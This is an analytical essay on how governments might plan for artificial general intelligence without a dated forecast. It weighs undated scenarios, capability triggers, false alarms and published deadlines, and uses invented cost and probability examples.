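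Some of these problems could begin before AGI exists. A narrower model might help someone make a virus, and a government might attack a rival that it wrongly believes is close to AGI. In his spoken statement, Mitre asked the government to learn what current systems can do, experiment with military uses and write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Officials could start all of this without a forecast, but they would not know how much to spend, because "plausible" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance.

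Mitre and Predd also argue that if the United States assumes AGI will not arrive and it does, the country risks being "intellectually bankrupt" at that moment. This is a strong argument for research and contingency plans, which are cheap. It is weaker for projects that cost billions, because spending that much to prepare for something that never happens would also be a mistake.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs article, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying forces, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest situations those forces might produce. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. However, their examples are all crises that happened. A fuller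 comparison would include crises that governments prepared for but never faced, such as a Soviet invasion of West Germany (though the preparations may have helped to prevent it).

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), RAND's paper on resilience, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Jackson doubts that the race to AGI has a finish line anyone could recognize. He expects AI accidents to become routine, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to complicated systems in which one failure can set off another. A country that handles these accidents well could therefore get more out of AI than one that builds AGI first. He illustrates this with a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs.

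The size of this advantage depends on how bad the accidents are. In an invented example, AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, and accidents cost the leader $95 billion, leaving a net gain of $5 billion. The runner-up's costs are 5% lower, at $90.25 billion, so it gains $9.75 billion a year. If it starts three years late, it overtakes the leader's total about six years after the leader began. But if accidents cost the leader only $50 billion a year, the runner-up doesn't catch up until 63 years after the leader began. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters more in worse futures. His claim that it can be worthwhile in any future is reasonable, but a finance ministry would still need to know which future to budget for.

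Jackson also sets aside the extreme cases, including human extinction. His proposals, such as limiting how fast AI agents can act and keeping ways to run infrastructure without AI, would help with accidents that are already happening but would do much less against the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, address the transition to AGI more directly. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against adversaries' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes.

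### Several thresholds instead of one

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), concludes that the risks grow as AI gets better at reasoning and acts more independently, and do not depend on a single milestone. Some participants warned against basing policy on any one timeline, because past forecasts had been unreliable. Participants broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early, and many wanted "no-regrets" measures that would be useful in a wide range of futures.

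This is a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree that AGI has arrived. If AI can help a terrorist make a weapon in 2028, it hardly matters whether it can also do an accountant's job. But each dangerous ability has its own arrival date, so the approach replaces one unknown date with several. The report also says that the risks emerge gradually, which would let governments learn as they went, but that they could emerge rapidly once systems become more autonomous. Governments would need to have finished their preparations before a rapid change like that.

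The Future of Life Institute co-organized and funded the meeting, and also paid for the practitioners' survey. Attendees may therefore have been more inclined than most officials to support early action. The report still includes the opposing view that AGI is too distant, or too incoherent a concept, to deserve policymakers' attention now.

### What an undated plan leaves out

Nobody can score an undated scenario for accuracy. If Mitre says that AGI is plausible, its failure to arrive by 2040 will not prove him wrong, so officials cannot use his record to decide whether to trust his next warning. This matters less for crisis games, which exist to give people practice, just as a fire drill can be useful even if the building never burns down. It matters more when officials use a paper to decide how seriously to take AGI. They could still test parts of an undated argument. For example, they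 could check Jackson's expectation of frequent accidents every year if someone first defined "frequent".

An undated plan also has no deadlines for its preparations. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* partly addresses this by saying that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. A ministry following that advice would start early, but it still wouldn't know which of twenty projects to start first. A date can help it choose. Negele and co-authors chose their six-month target for the EU's expert report partly to leave governments time to act on its findings.

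The third objection is that institutions without a deadline may assume they have plenty of time. CNAS answers that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions before it is too late, but a department can agree with that and still put the work off until next year's budget. Chorev and Predd warn that events could force leaders to respond "this decade, if not during this presidential term", and Mitre set his question to the senators "in the next few years". All three use an approximate date when they want officials to hurry, but none attaches a probability to it.

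### A project that takes four years

Suppose a government is considering manual controls that would keep the power grid running if AI disrupted it. The project takes four years, so if work starts in January 2027, it ends in December 2030. The controls will prevent $50 billion of damage, but only if they are ready when AGI arrives. The government could instead wait until January 2029 for a design that costs $2 billion less. These figures and the three forecasters in the table are invented.

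| | Early forecaster | Late, uncertain forecaster | Late, confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for AGI | End of 2030 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Chance of AGI before the controls are ready, if work starts in 2027 | 50% | 14% | 1% |
| The same chance, if work starts in 2029 | 64% | 22% | 3% |
| Risk added by waiting | 14 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Expected cost of waiting | $7 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |

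The expected cost of waiting is the added risk multiplied by $50 billion. For the early forecaster and the late, uncertain one, this exceeds the $2 billion saved by waiting, so both would start in 2027. The late, confident forecaster would wait. The late, uncertain forecaster therefore makes the same decision as the early one, whose median is about eight years earlier, and a different decision from the late, confident one, whose median is the same. The decision depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the controls are ready, and on how much starting later raises that chance.

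The early and late forecasts do lead to different decisions about temporary protection. Suppose the government could spend another $2 billion to install cruder controls by the end of 2027. These would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived between 2028 and 2030, before the full controls were ready. The early forecaster puts the chance of AGI arriving in those years at 40%, which makes the cruder controls worth $4 billion, so she would buy them. The late, uncertain forecaster puts the chance at 12%, which makes them worth only $1.2 billion, so she would not.

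An early date therefore strengthens the case for quick projects over slow ones. If Kokotajlo's April 2026 median of about mid-2029 is right, a four-year project started in 2027 will probably finish too late, and governments should look first for protection they can have within a year or two.

The example also gives supporters of undated planning their best reply, which is that the government does not need a full forecast. Waiting saves $2 billion and puts $50 billion at risk, so the government should start now if it thinks the delay would add more than 4 percentage points of risk. Officials who disagree about whether the true figure is 8 or 14 points can still agree to start. But they do have to judge whether it is above 4 points, and they cannot judge that from a scenario without dates or probabilities.

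### When a 5% chance is enough

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare even if AGI or ASI has only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. With the same invented damage figure of $50 billion, a 5% chance of loss would justify spending up to $2.5 billion on protection that worked immediately. That would pay for a serious programme, so they are right that governments cannot dismiss the threat just because it is unlikely.

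The argument is weaker for slow projects. If the 5% is spread evenly across the five years, only one percentage point falls in the fifth year, after a four-year project ends. The manual controls would then be worth only $0.5 billion within the five years. They might still be worth building for their value in later years, which the 5% does not cover.

The argument also gives no way to rank AGI against other threats. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two equally effective programmes, one for AGI and one for pandemics, and a pandemic has a 10% chance of causing as much damage as AGI over the same period. The ministry should choose the pandemic programme if the chance of AGI is 5%, and the AGI programme if it is 20%. Many other dangers would also pass a 5% test. A country that faces twenty independent dangers, each with a 5% chance, has a 64% chance of suffering at least one. The country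 would be foolish to ignore them all, but it probably could not afford to prepare fully for each.

If losing control of superintelligence would be a thousand times as bad as a pandemic, it should come first in this example whether its chance is 20%, 5% or even 0.1%. The case for putting it first would then depend on the size of the harm and on whether the programme could prevent it, not on the 5% estimate. Officials should be careful with such large numbers, because they could justify almost any expense or restriction.

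Some measures avoid part of this problem because they protect against several threats. Jackson points out that better biosecurity would help with natural diseases even if AI never caused an outbreak. A ministry could justify much of the cost without deciding how likely AGI is. These measures still use money and staff, so calling them "no-regrets" is slightly too generous. Defences with no other use, such as ways to contain a superintelligence, are harder to justify.

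### Plans triggered by warning signs

A government could instead write a plan now and carry it out only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. This would cost little at first and would not require a date, but officials would need a measure of capability they trust and a response they have agreed on in advance.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for AI that can automate significant portions of research and development, work independently for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. These are better signs than exam scores, but "significant" doesn't set a threshold. Some officials would count the 26% of research and development that Anthropic says Claude leads as significant, and others would wait for 50%. The federation also proposes that the government test AI systems itself, set up secure channels through which companies can report incidents,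 and create a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Without such measures, the government would depend on companies to tell it that the signs had appeared.

The warning must also come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government fears AI with a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one work year, and sets its trigger at 16 hours, roughly the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the government has 49 months, just enough for a four-year project. If each takes four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it has 28 months.

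To get four years' warning at the faster rate, the government would have to act when the horizon was about half an hour, twelve doublings before the danger level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past half an hour in February 2025. Triggers therefore suit responses that take weeks or months, such as restricting access to a model or moving staff. For a project that takes years, a trigger that looks sensible today may already be too late. The crisis itself can be the first clear warning. In RAND's exercises, which Smith and colleagues helped to run, each scenario is both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

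False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in a given period, and a warning system would detect it 80% of the time but also go off 10% of the time when AGI was not coming. The chance of a correct alarm is 4% (0.05 × 0.8) and the chance of a false one is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so about 70% of alarms would be false. A government could accept that rate if the response were an inspection or an emergency meeting, but not if it were an attack on another country.

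Some strategists have proposed a doctrine called MAIM, short for mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to reach superintelligence. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that intelligence about the rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also prevent the attack.

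In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than its arrival, because states may misjudge one another's capabilities. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are mistaken. A trigger based on a rival's progress has to work even though leaders may misjudge that progress. Practitioners disagree about whether there will be reliable warning signs, so governments should not rely on triggers for anything that must not come late.

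### The costs of naming a year

A single published year gives officials a deadline, but it can also discredit good advice. In the same collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027 and warns that competition is leading companies to cut corners on safety. The warning could be true whether AI reaches that level in 2027 or 2032, but if the forecast is wrong, some readers will probably dismiss the warning too. *AI 2027* runs the same risk because of its title, even though its authors' median forecasts were later.

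Naming a year could also change what rivals do. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) consider the point at which researchers understand the route to AGI well enough that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten it. They argue that if governments think they have reached that point, their willingness to share research and cooperate may change quite suddenly. If the American government publicly planned for AGI in 2028, China might believe the date and speed up its own work, whereas a range of dates would send a weaker signal.

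The most practical drawback of planning for a particular year is that a government might cancel its preparations once that year passes. The invented forecaster in the first section gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 11% chance in 2028. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, she has to divide her remaining probabilities by 0.8, which raises the figure for 2028 to about 14%. A government that took her most likely year as its deadline and stopped preparing in January 2028 would be stopping when AGI was about as likely to arrive in the coming year as it had been in 2027.
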